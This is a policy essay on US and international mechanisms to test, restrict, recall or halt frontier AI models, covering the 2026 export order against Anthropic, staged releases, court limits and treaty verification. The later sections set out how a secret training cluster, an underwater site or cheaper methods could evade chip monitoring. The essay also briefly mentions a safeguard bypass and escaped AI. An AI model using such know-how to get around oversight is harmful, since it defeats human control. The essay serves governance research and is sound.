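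Congress could therefore keep the 18-month deadline for binding standards but start access, incident reporting and funding sooner. According to Bullock, the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre. The centre's budget is now $10 million. Starting that funding at once would shorten the wait more than a tighter deadline would, because the office lacks the staff to meet one.

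### Emergency powers already in US law

A president who wanted to stop a dangerous model before any of these bills passed would have to use laws written for other purposes. The best known is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders the government considers necessary for national defence. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Another part of the Act lets officials demand information from industry, and President Biden relied on it for the reporting rule that never took effect.

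In an AI emergency, the government could use these powers to get a company's engineers working on a defence against a cyberattack, or to reserve computing power for testing and repair. A little-noticed provision of the Act also lets companies make voluntary agreements at the government's request, with a defence against competition-law claims. Developers that wanted to share safety findings, or perhaps even slow down together, might find that more useful than an order.

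The Act gives a president much less power to stop AI development. Congress wrote it to increase industrial production, and nothing in it plainly allows a president to forbid a company to train or release a model. A creative lawyer could argue that the government may claim priority on the chips that a training run needs. But before using the Act's allocation power to control a civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. A court might also reject the argument as a pretext. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress keeps renewing them, which makes them an unreliable basis for a permanent safety system.

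Export controls proved more forceful in practice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, because of a security vulnerability. Bullock explains that this in effect meant withdrawing the model from the public. So the US government could already force something very close to a recall, at short notice and without an AI law.

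Bullock thinks the decision may have been justified but the method was a serious problem. The government was apparently taken by surprise and used powers that were not designed for frontier AI, might not survive a legal challenge and gave the company no due process. The power's reach also depends on a popular model happening to have foreign users. An order about foreign nationals would disrupt a company with many foreign researchers but leave an all-American team free to use the same model to build its successor. US export rules also generally do not cover published software, so they offer little help with an open-weight model after its release.

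The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has a similar gap. It allows the government to block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, once a president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The government could use it to stop a company from sending a model's weights to a foreign buyer, but it would be a poor basis for stopping an American company from training a model for American customers, however dangerous the model was.

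The government can also pressure a company through its purchasing. During a 2026 dispute over the government's access to Anthropic's models, the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk, Axios reported. A company with that label can lose government business. The label does not make a model safer, and in this dispute the government wanted more access to the technology.

Existing law thus gives a president several ways to hurt an AI company or cut off its customers, but no clear way to order a test, a repair or a halt to training. Some Republicans want a more direct power. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee handling the FRONTIER Act, supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

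### Why a stolen or published model is beyond recall

A kill switch works only on copies that someone under the government's authority controls. A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in an hour and a half. Running the model takes a single powerful server, a tiny fraction of the hardware needed for training.

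If a model were stolen, an order to withdraw it would stop the developer and its customers from using it but not the thief, who could remove the safeguards and use the model in secret. The order might even make matters worse if it took the model away from people using it to defend their systems. Publishing a model's weights puts even more copies beyond an authority's control. A government could ask websites to delete an open-weight model, which would slow its spread a little, but people in many countries would already have it on their own machines.

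Every power in the table that depends on the developer's control of a model, from correction to limits on internal use, therefore becomes much weaker once others have the weights. An authority could still halt the next training run, but a rival that had stolen the current model would be closer to building the next one itself.

Companies can make theft harder by storing the weights on few machines, limiting which employees can read them and vetting those employees. They can also restrict how much data leaves those machines. At one megabit per second, copying V3 would take about two months instead of an hour and a half, which would give security staff a good chance of noticing. A busy service has to send out data faster than that, so a practical limit would be looser. These measures don't fully protect a model's abilities, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers the original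 gives to customers.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers both ways of losing control of a model's weights, theft and publication. A developer's framework would have to cover how it protects unpublished weights from theft and tampering, and any unauthorised access to them would count as a critical safety incident. The text also gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer that decided to publish a model's weights could have to reassess the model's catastrophic risk first, while a review could still make a difference.

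Outside researchers can study open models closely, and users do not depend on a company that may raise its prices or withdraw the product. A requirement to protect weights before release preserves the option of these benefits, since a developer can still publish the weights later but cannot take them back once they have been published or stolen. Strong security is therefore one of the few measures that both supporters and opponents of open models have reason to want, at least until someone has tested the model.

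## Intervention without a statute, and limits on official power

In 2026 the US government influenced when several frontier models came out and who could use them, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose. Officials relied on older laws, voluntary arrangements and companies' reluctance to refuse the White House.

| Step | Legal basis | What companies did | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
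| 2 June: order asking for early access to models | The president's authority over federal agencies, which puts no duty on companies | Could take part or decline | The order, but not the classified tests |
| 12 June: export order on two Anthropic models | Export-control law, on a disputed reading | Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone | Anthropic's statement, then the letter itself once Bloomberg published it |
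| Late June: request to stagger GPT-5.6 | None needed for a request | OpenAI started with a small group of partners | Leaks and OpenAI's announcement |
| July: officials decide who gets new models | The June order mentions only voluntary collaboration | Had run their own access programmes until then | Anonymous accounts and a White House denial |
| August: testing framework | The June order | Large developers saw it in advance | An announcement without a text |
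| 29 September: second order and industry accord | The president's general authority | Agreed to the accord | The order and the vice president's remarks |
| October: demands for incident reports, and for outside auditors by 31 December | No law requires either | Still had time to hire auditors in early December | Public announcements |

### An order that ruled out licensing

The White House nearly abandoned the idea of reviewing models. In May it invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on the subject, then canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary reviews would become a licensing system.

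Trump signed a similar order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days. The cancelled draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The shorter period makes the work more manageable. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that pace, officials using the full period would have been examining about six models at once under the draft, but about two under the final order.

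The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before it goes on general sale. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can be the only users, and it lets officials help choose them. A short review could therefore become a long restriction without anyone violating the order.

One clause of the order says that nothing in the section on model reviews authorises a licensing requirement. But the clause covers only that section, agencies keep all their other legal powers, and nobody can enforce the order in court. A company that felt forced into a "voluntary" review would need another law to sue under.

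### The 18-day export order against Anthropic

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. At 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

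The two sides described the danger differently. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that the company had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. If so, voluntary testing had not produced agreement on how safe the model was or how safe it needed to be.

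Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a particular company that it now needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Yet the letter restricted foreign nationals from all countries and identified no military use.

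It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein explains that the House thought the bill necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered such access.

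Commerce could answer that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. That concern is serious, but engineers can also reconstruct source code from ordinary software with enough effort, and the rules do not treat sharing that software with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay calls it novel and uncertain. The sceptical view looks stronger on remote access.

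A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, which would normally leave a court little to decide. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the licence requirement. DW reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and address them proactively, among other things. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That phrase is so vague that other developers can learn little from it about how to avoid similar restrictions.

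The order was very effective as an emergency stop. Within hours it removed a model that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use. The decision-making behind it was much weaker. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

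Anthropic argued that if a narrow way round the safeguards justified a recall, no developer could release anything, because every safeguard has such weaknesses. The earlier worked example supports this. An authority whose standard every model fails will stop safe models as well as dangerous ones. Even if the authority never missed a dangerous model, the expected loss at a 10 per cent chance of danger would be 11, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

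### Requests that were hard to refuse

On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Stan calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request grew out of talks with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office, which both advise the president but have no legal power to license a model.

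OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company knew it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners. OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. DW reported in July that the company was about to release the model more widely.

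Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) offers some support for this, citing a source who told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Still, OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two newest models at 90 minutes' notice, and a company in that position doesn't need an explicit threat to understand that refusing might harm its business.

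In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were deciding which companies and organisations would get the latest models, according to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the recipients themselves, through programmes that gave selected partners early access for cyber defence. One source said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of the partners.

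A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies. The official said that companies took part in tests and meetings by choice, and that they alone decided when and how widely to release their models. This may describe the law accurately, but it is hard to reconcile with what Altman reportedly told staff. A government that chooses a model's first customers has a great deal of control over its release, even without formally approving it.

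That control matters outside the AI industry, because a bank or hospital that officials leave off the list may have to defend itself without the tools its competitors have. The June order set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The order did not have the clearinghouse choose customers, but according to CNBC's source, the version launched in July as Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of that too.

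The restrictions may also have protected less than officials hoped. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks called this "how you lose the AI race". He may overstate the harm from a few weeks' delay, but keeping an American model from the public gives defenders little extra time if attackers can soon get a similar one elsewhere.

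### A secret framework and a public accord

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the testing framework. On 3 August the White House declared it final without disclosing the document, its measures or when companies would start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Days before the announcement, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess 2026) had listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary as open questions. CBS News reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

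*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had been able to read the government's framework, while most open-source developers had not. A company that knows how a review works can plan its tests and launch date around it, while a smaller rival who hasn't seen the framework has to guess. A coalition from both left and right asked for the framework to be published. The government could at least have published how long a review can last and how a developer can challenge the result without helping hackers.

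On 29 September Trump signed a further order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The administration also announced an accord with the AI industry. The vice president presented the accord as proof that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

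The White House's Super Intelligence Force then asked for more than the June order had. It demanded incident reports in October, and it also wants developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The audits could produce useful evidence if the auditors are good. But no federal statute determines what the auditors must see, whether they can publish their findings or what happens to a company that hires none. The next president could drop the arrangement, much as President Trump ended the basis for the Biden administration's reporting rule.

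### The Department of War and Anthropic

The harshest measures of the year came out of a contract negotiation between Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic wanted to restrict military use of its models, particularly for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

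The disagreement over surveillance is understandable because much surveillance is legal. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained in an interview with Mounk that the government needs a warrant to wiretap an American but can often acquire data about Americans in other ways. A capable model might be able to read all of that data, which officials could never do themselves.

In February the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Winter and Bullock write that the government apparently abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company for taking legal positions in a negotiation. They add that officials had taken or threatened steps to force an AI company to change a model. The department's defenders can reply that a military cannot depend on a supplier that might refuse a lawful task during an operation. Defense Secretary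 Pete Hegseth was still defending the decision in June, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move".

The department's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to use a label that can also shut a company out of other defence contractors' supply chains.

Anthropic sued the government. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The company was still fighting the blacklisting in mid-June, according to Rozenshtein.

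The dispute also made the June export order look suspicious. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and some observers wondered whether officials were targeting Anthropic. The evidence is mixed. If the government was responding to a warning from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, a simple vendetta seems less likely. But the letter did not specifically explain the danger, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were targeting the company.

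### Three objections to building capacity

Winter and Bullock expect critics to say that regulators with new powers will use them too readily. They reply that the measures they propose are modest, and that elected officials should supervise regulators instead of keeping them weak. The export order partly supports this reply. Commerce had a very strong power designed for another purpose, but its testing centre was very small. Better testers could have told Lutnick quickly whether the reported flaw was serious, and a power to order repairs would have given him a milder option than a ban. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, the government would improvise under pressure and overreach.

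The objection still has some force, because modest measures expanded. The order of 2 June only invited companies to share their models, and before the end of the month officials were reportedly approving OpenAI's customers one by one. This is close to what Sacks said the industry feared. The invitation gave officials a ready-made reason to take part in choosing partners, though it may not have caused the approvals, since OpenAI was already talking to the government.

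Critics might also say that flexible powers weaken democratic control. An agency that skips public consultation, for example, can act faster, but people lose a chance to object. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic control are often in tension. They answer that an unprepared government is more likely to do something far less democratic, such as taking over AI development in a rush.

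The events of 2026 are a milder version of what they fear. Much of the secrecy came from acting without a statute, since the testing framework, unlike a bill, had no public text that legislators could amend. But Winter and Bullock also rely on the White House to keep agencies in check, and this part of their reply is weak. In 2026 White House offices made the requests to OpenAI and kept the framework secret, and one of them reportedly received informal reports from the Commerce Department's testing centre. Only Congress and the courts could have restrained those offices.

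Finally, Winter and Bullock consider the danger that a government would use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its enemies. They largely accept this objection, so they do not recommend expanding emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act. They add that many measures improve a government's ability to protect citizens more than its ability to threaten them.

That seems right about testing, but declining to create new emergency powers does little when existing ones are so broad. The government needed no new law to blacklist Anthropic or to force its models off the market. Congress would have to narrow existing laws to prevent a repeat. Winter and Bullock's list of proposals doesn't include this.

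Their suggestion to make security standards a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Department of War already does for cybersecurity, could even add to the problem. It would be an inexpensive way to protect model weights, but it depends on companies needing the government's business, and the department exploited the same dependence against Anthropic. Public standards that apply to every bidder would be much harder to abuse than a label for a single company.

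### Safeguards

A law can limit officials' power by specifying which orders they may give. If Commerce could have ordered only a repair to Fable's safeguards or a temporary block on its cybersecurity work, most customers could have kept using the model for everything else. A power can also be too narrow, as with the requirement of "imminent" harm in Anthropic's draft bill. A better law would probably define the dangers broadly and make officials start with the mildest order that would work.

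Publishing reasons would have helped in every episode of 2026. An authority can keep a hacking technique secret and still publish what kind of danger it sees, which law it is using and what the company has to do. Just Security urged Commerce to do much the same, and to explain whether other models might have similar weaknesses. Other companies could then repair their models before receiving an order. Published reasons would also make it easier to tell a security decision from a political one, although an official could still invent a plausible reason.

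Time limits force officials to review their decisions. If emergency orders lapsed after 14 days unless a judge extended them, Commerce would have had to justify its order against Anthropic by 26 June, four days before it lifted the restrictions. A similar limit could apply to the stage when only trusted partners can use a new model. Informal requests are harder to limit because they have no clear beginning or end. Congress could require officials to put any request to delay or restrict a model in writing, with an expiry date.

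Court review is less effective than it looks. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency, so a company generally has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Such cases take time, as Anthropic's case against the Department of War shows. Companies with the most to lose may also prefer to negotiate, because the government can hurt them in other ways. Anthropic objected publicly to the export order but complied within hours. A law could help by guaranteeing a hearing within days and letting customers as well as developers sue. Judges would also need access to the secret evidence and to independent technical experts.

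Members of both parties in Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to demand the legal and technical basis for the order, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. But Kessler's account of how the decision was made emerged only in July, after the models were back. Oversight would be quicker if officials had to tell the relevant committees about any order or request within, say, 48 hours. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes new regulation, took the episode as a reason for Congress to pass a framework for AI. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

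A particularly promising safeguard, according to Winter and Bullock, is to let governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Technical bodies would develop tests of how reliably a system refuses, and legislation would forbid officials from using systems that do badly. A government that wants to break the law today needs many people to cooperate, and some of them will refuse or talk to the press. AI systems that carried out every instruction would make those people unnecessary, and the safeguard is meant to replace the check they provide.

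Requiring AI systems to follow the law would not have settled the dispute with the Department of War, which was about uses the department considered lawful. A law-following system would presumably have analysed legally acquired data about Americans without objecting. Someone would also have to tell the system what the law is when lawyers disagree, and a government could train the system on its own interpretation. The requirement seems most useful against plainly illegal orders, such as an order to rig an election. It could not replace legislation on what the government may do with AI.

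### What the Supreme Court lets Congress delegate

Winter and Bullock note that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited Congress's ability to delegate rule-making to agencies. Those decisions are a bigger obstacle to improvised intervention than to a carefully written statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political significance. An agency would therefore struggle to justify halting frontier training under an old law that never mentions AI. A halting order would be much more likely to survive a court challenge under a law that expressly allows it, as the draft SAFE AI Act would.

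*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the 40-year-old practice of judges accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If a court had ruled on whether access to Fable was an export, it would have had to decide for itself what the statute meant. The Court also recognised that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term. So an agency could still update the meaning of "frontier model", as Winter and Bullock want, if the statute assigns it that task and sets boundaries.

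Those boundaries need not be very tight. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a broad delegation because Congress had given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Congress could probably meet that standard by directing a regulator to cover the models most capable of causing mass casualties and listing the evidence to consider. Letting the regulator restrict any AI system "in the public interest" would be riskier. A licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act would need particularly clear drafting, because so much of the economy could depend on licensing decisions.

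Emergency laws have limits too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, even though it lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. Courts would probably be sceptical of a president who tried to use the same Act to control domestic AI development. An AI regulator might also have to go to court for some of its fines instead of imposing them itself, because the Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties.

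The Court has also made it difficult to protect a regulator from the president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it ruled that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss the sole director of a powerful consumer agency. Some older agencies have several commissioners, whom the president can remove only for good cause under a 1935 precedent. But in 2025 the Court let President Trump remove members of two employment boards and the Federal Trade Commission while they challenged their dismissals in court. Congress should therefore assume that a president can dismiss whoever runs a strong AI regulator.

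That weakens the earlier suggestion of a fixed term for the director of the testing centre, although a body that only tests models and reports its findings exercises less executive power, so its director may be easier to protect from dismissal. The other suggestion, that Congress and the White House should get the findings at the same time, does not depend on who holds the job. A president could still dismiss a director over an unwelcome finding, but Congress would already have it. Congress could also require testers to preserve their records and publish a summary by a set date.

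## Building an international ability to halt development

A US regulator with every power described so far could stop American companies but not Chinese ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The six-month estimate may now be too high, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 largely matched GPT-5.6 within weeks.

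The fear of being overtaken is also a reason not to pause at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said "I don't know", partly because China might continue.

Governments that cannot agree to halt AI development might still agree to build the ability to do so. A government that thinks AI is fairly safe can sign because it doesn't expect that ability to be used, and one that distrusts its rival can sign because monitoring would reveal much more about what the rival is doing. The same monitoring would help against terrorists. Building the ability to halt could take years, which is a reason to start before anyone wants a halt. The drawback is that governments would have to accept foreign inspectors long before any halt.

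### The "off switch"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, believes that AI will probably cause human extinction if development continues as it is. It favours a worldwide halt that might last decades. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of its position recommends starting with an "off switch" if a halt is not yet politically feasible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines this as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. The switch could allow halts of different lengths that cover different activities.

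Governments would mainly monitor the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, because large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count, and few companies can make them. Depending on the danger, a halt might have to cover pre-training, post-training and the use of finished models. Governments might also have to restrict research that makes training cheaper.

Barnett and Scher are much vaguer about who would give the order. They mention the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries as possibilities, and leave open the chain of command, the tolerable number of false alarms and the detailed design. They suggest that a minimal version might operate only inside the United States, which would make it a domestic halting order like those in the American bills, with the same weakness abroad.

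If someone used the switch, Barnett and Scher expect up to three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an escaped AI system. A pause of months or years would give them time to negotiate, and a moratorium could then last until researchers knew how to build such systems safely. Narrow uses of AI, for instance in medicine, could continue.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, would impose an immediate halt. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training even DeepSeek's cheap V3 model took about three times the upper limit, so the treaty would stop all frontier training, while an off switch would let it continue until someone ordered a halt. Both need the same monitoring, and the draft is the most detailed account of how that monitoring might work.

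Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI, and rate the risks of each:

| Trajectory | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | Washington races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
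| Light touch | Companies make most of the decisions | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rivals deter each other by threatening to wreck dangerous projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the top row assumes that countries use the switch. If none did, the risk of losing control would stay about the same. The low rating for the risk of war also looks optimistic. The draft treaty would let countries sabotage or bomb the data centres of a government that was building superintelligence, even one that had never signed, though only as a last resort. This is rather close to the threat of sabotage, which they rate as having a high risk of war.

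### Locating and counting the chips

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely.

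Officials would start from sales records, because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore track most new chips from the start. Taiwan's disputed status makes signing a treaty with China difficult. However, Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

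Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Large data centres can be detected by their size, heat and power lines, since 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult.

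### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors would be stationed permanently at registered sites and would use cameras and measure power use and network traffic. Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world.

A country could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Both countries would have to accept the inspectors, and no country would have to allow more than 20 such inspections a year. Military data centres could have less intrusive checks. Armed forces probably wouldn't accept the treaty otherwise, but these centres are also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

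### Verifying what large computations are for

An inspector who can see that 10,000 chips are busy still doesn't know whether they are running existing models for customers or training a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one solution, called "compute accounting". The operator keeps a record of what each chip did. A verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and checks that the results match. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain outside the declared work for a violation.

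A data centre's operator would have little margin for error in showing that it had not carried out a forbidden training run. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a run of 10²⁴ calculations takes 16 H100s about two years, or roughly 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so its operator would have to account for more than 96 per cent of them to rule out such a run in that month. With 100,000 H100s, it would have to account for 99.6 per cent.

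A simpler method is to slow the connections between chips. With the techniques of 2025, training needed far more communication between chips than running a finished model did, so slow connections would prevent training but still let people run existing models. This may work less well for reinforcement learning, because it resembles ordinary use of a model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, all of which a violator would have to evade. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

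| Task | Usable now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Locating and counting chips | Sales records, satellite images, electricity data, intelligence | Location tracking that a government cannot defeat |
| Inspecting data centres | Inspectors, cameras, interviews, whistleblowers | Tamper-proof enclosures for servers |
| Verifying computations | Declarations by operators, questions to staff, switching chips off | Traffic taps, power sensors, trusted data centres for re-running work, secure records inside chips |

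Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that the methods based on people could give some assurance with little preparation. They thought a determined government could probably evade the technical methods until research had made substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and getting them into chips would take longer. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* still proposed only a schematic design for a device to record a cluster's traffic. If serious work began now, chips with these mechanisms might be ready between 2029 and 2032, a longer wait than the whole dangerous period in Li Gan's scenario.

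Governments could gain the ability to shut down whole data centres much sooner than the ability to stop only AI training, because an inspector can easily tell whether a data centre has been powered down. The draft treaty requires such a shutdown when nobody can verify what the chips are doing. But it would also cut off customers who were doing nothing dangerous, so governments would hesitate to order it. Better verification would let them stop the training and leave everything else running. A halt would then be much less disruptive, so the threat of one would be more credible.

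### Hidden facilities and cheaper training

A secret site does not have to be enormous. If 16 H100s can reach the treaty's limit in two years, 1,000 can reach it in 12 days. In a year, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Such a cluster would cost about $31 million, and Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone could find it. It would still be far smaller than a leading developer's data centre, so a violator would need more time or better methods.

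*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could secretly train frontier models under the sea and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a more ordinary problem, in which a country develops a better training method on a small secret cluster and then uses it in a large declared run. Inspectors who reviewed the declared run might spot the new method, but they would have nothing to review if the large run was secret too.

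Proponents reply that the technicians, suppliers and researchers on a secret project would all know something about it and could report it. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad. This argument works well for a programme with thousands of staff, but less well for one with a few dozen loyal engineers in a country where talking to foreigners is dangerous.

Every hiding place becomes more useful as training requires less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a fifth of a chip after four years to give the same protection. At the slower pace that Patel and Han measured, it would have to fall to about one chip. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues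 consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

They propose restricting the research itself. They acknowledge that this is normally a bad idea, but argue that the restrictions could be narrow, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff and perhaps a few hundred of those are essential. Governments could interview them, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in risky organisations. Since 1946, the United States has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment of invention, although its courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. AI research would be harder to contain, since much of it is already public and anyone with a computer can try a small experiment.

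AI itself now does some of this research. In August 2025, the treaty's drafters thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence just by running, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has changed. If a halt stopped training but left such models running, they could still look for cheaper ways to train their successors. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then also have to control how people use models, and that this is much harder to verify. This strengthens their case for building the switch early, but it also means that the 2025 design is probably no longer enough.

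### Deadlock and national advantage

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. If a halt is already in force, deadlock keeps the limits in place, but with an off switch, development continues until everyone with a veto agrees to stop it. If the council argued for a year over whether a model was dangerous, its developer could go ahead in the meantime.

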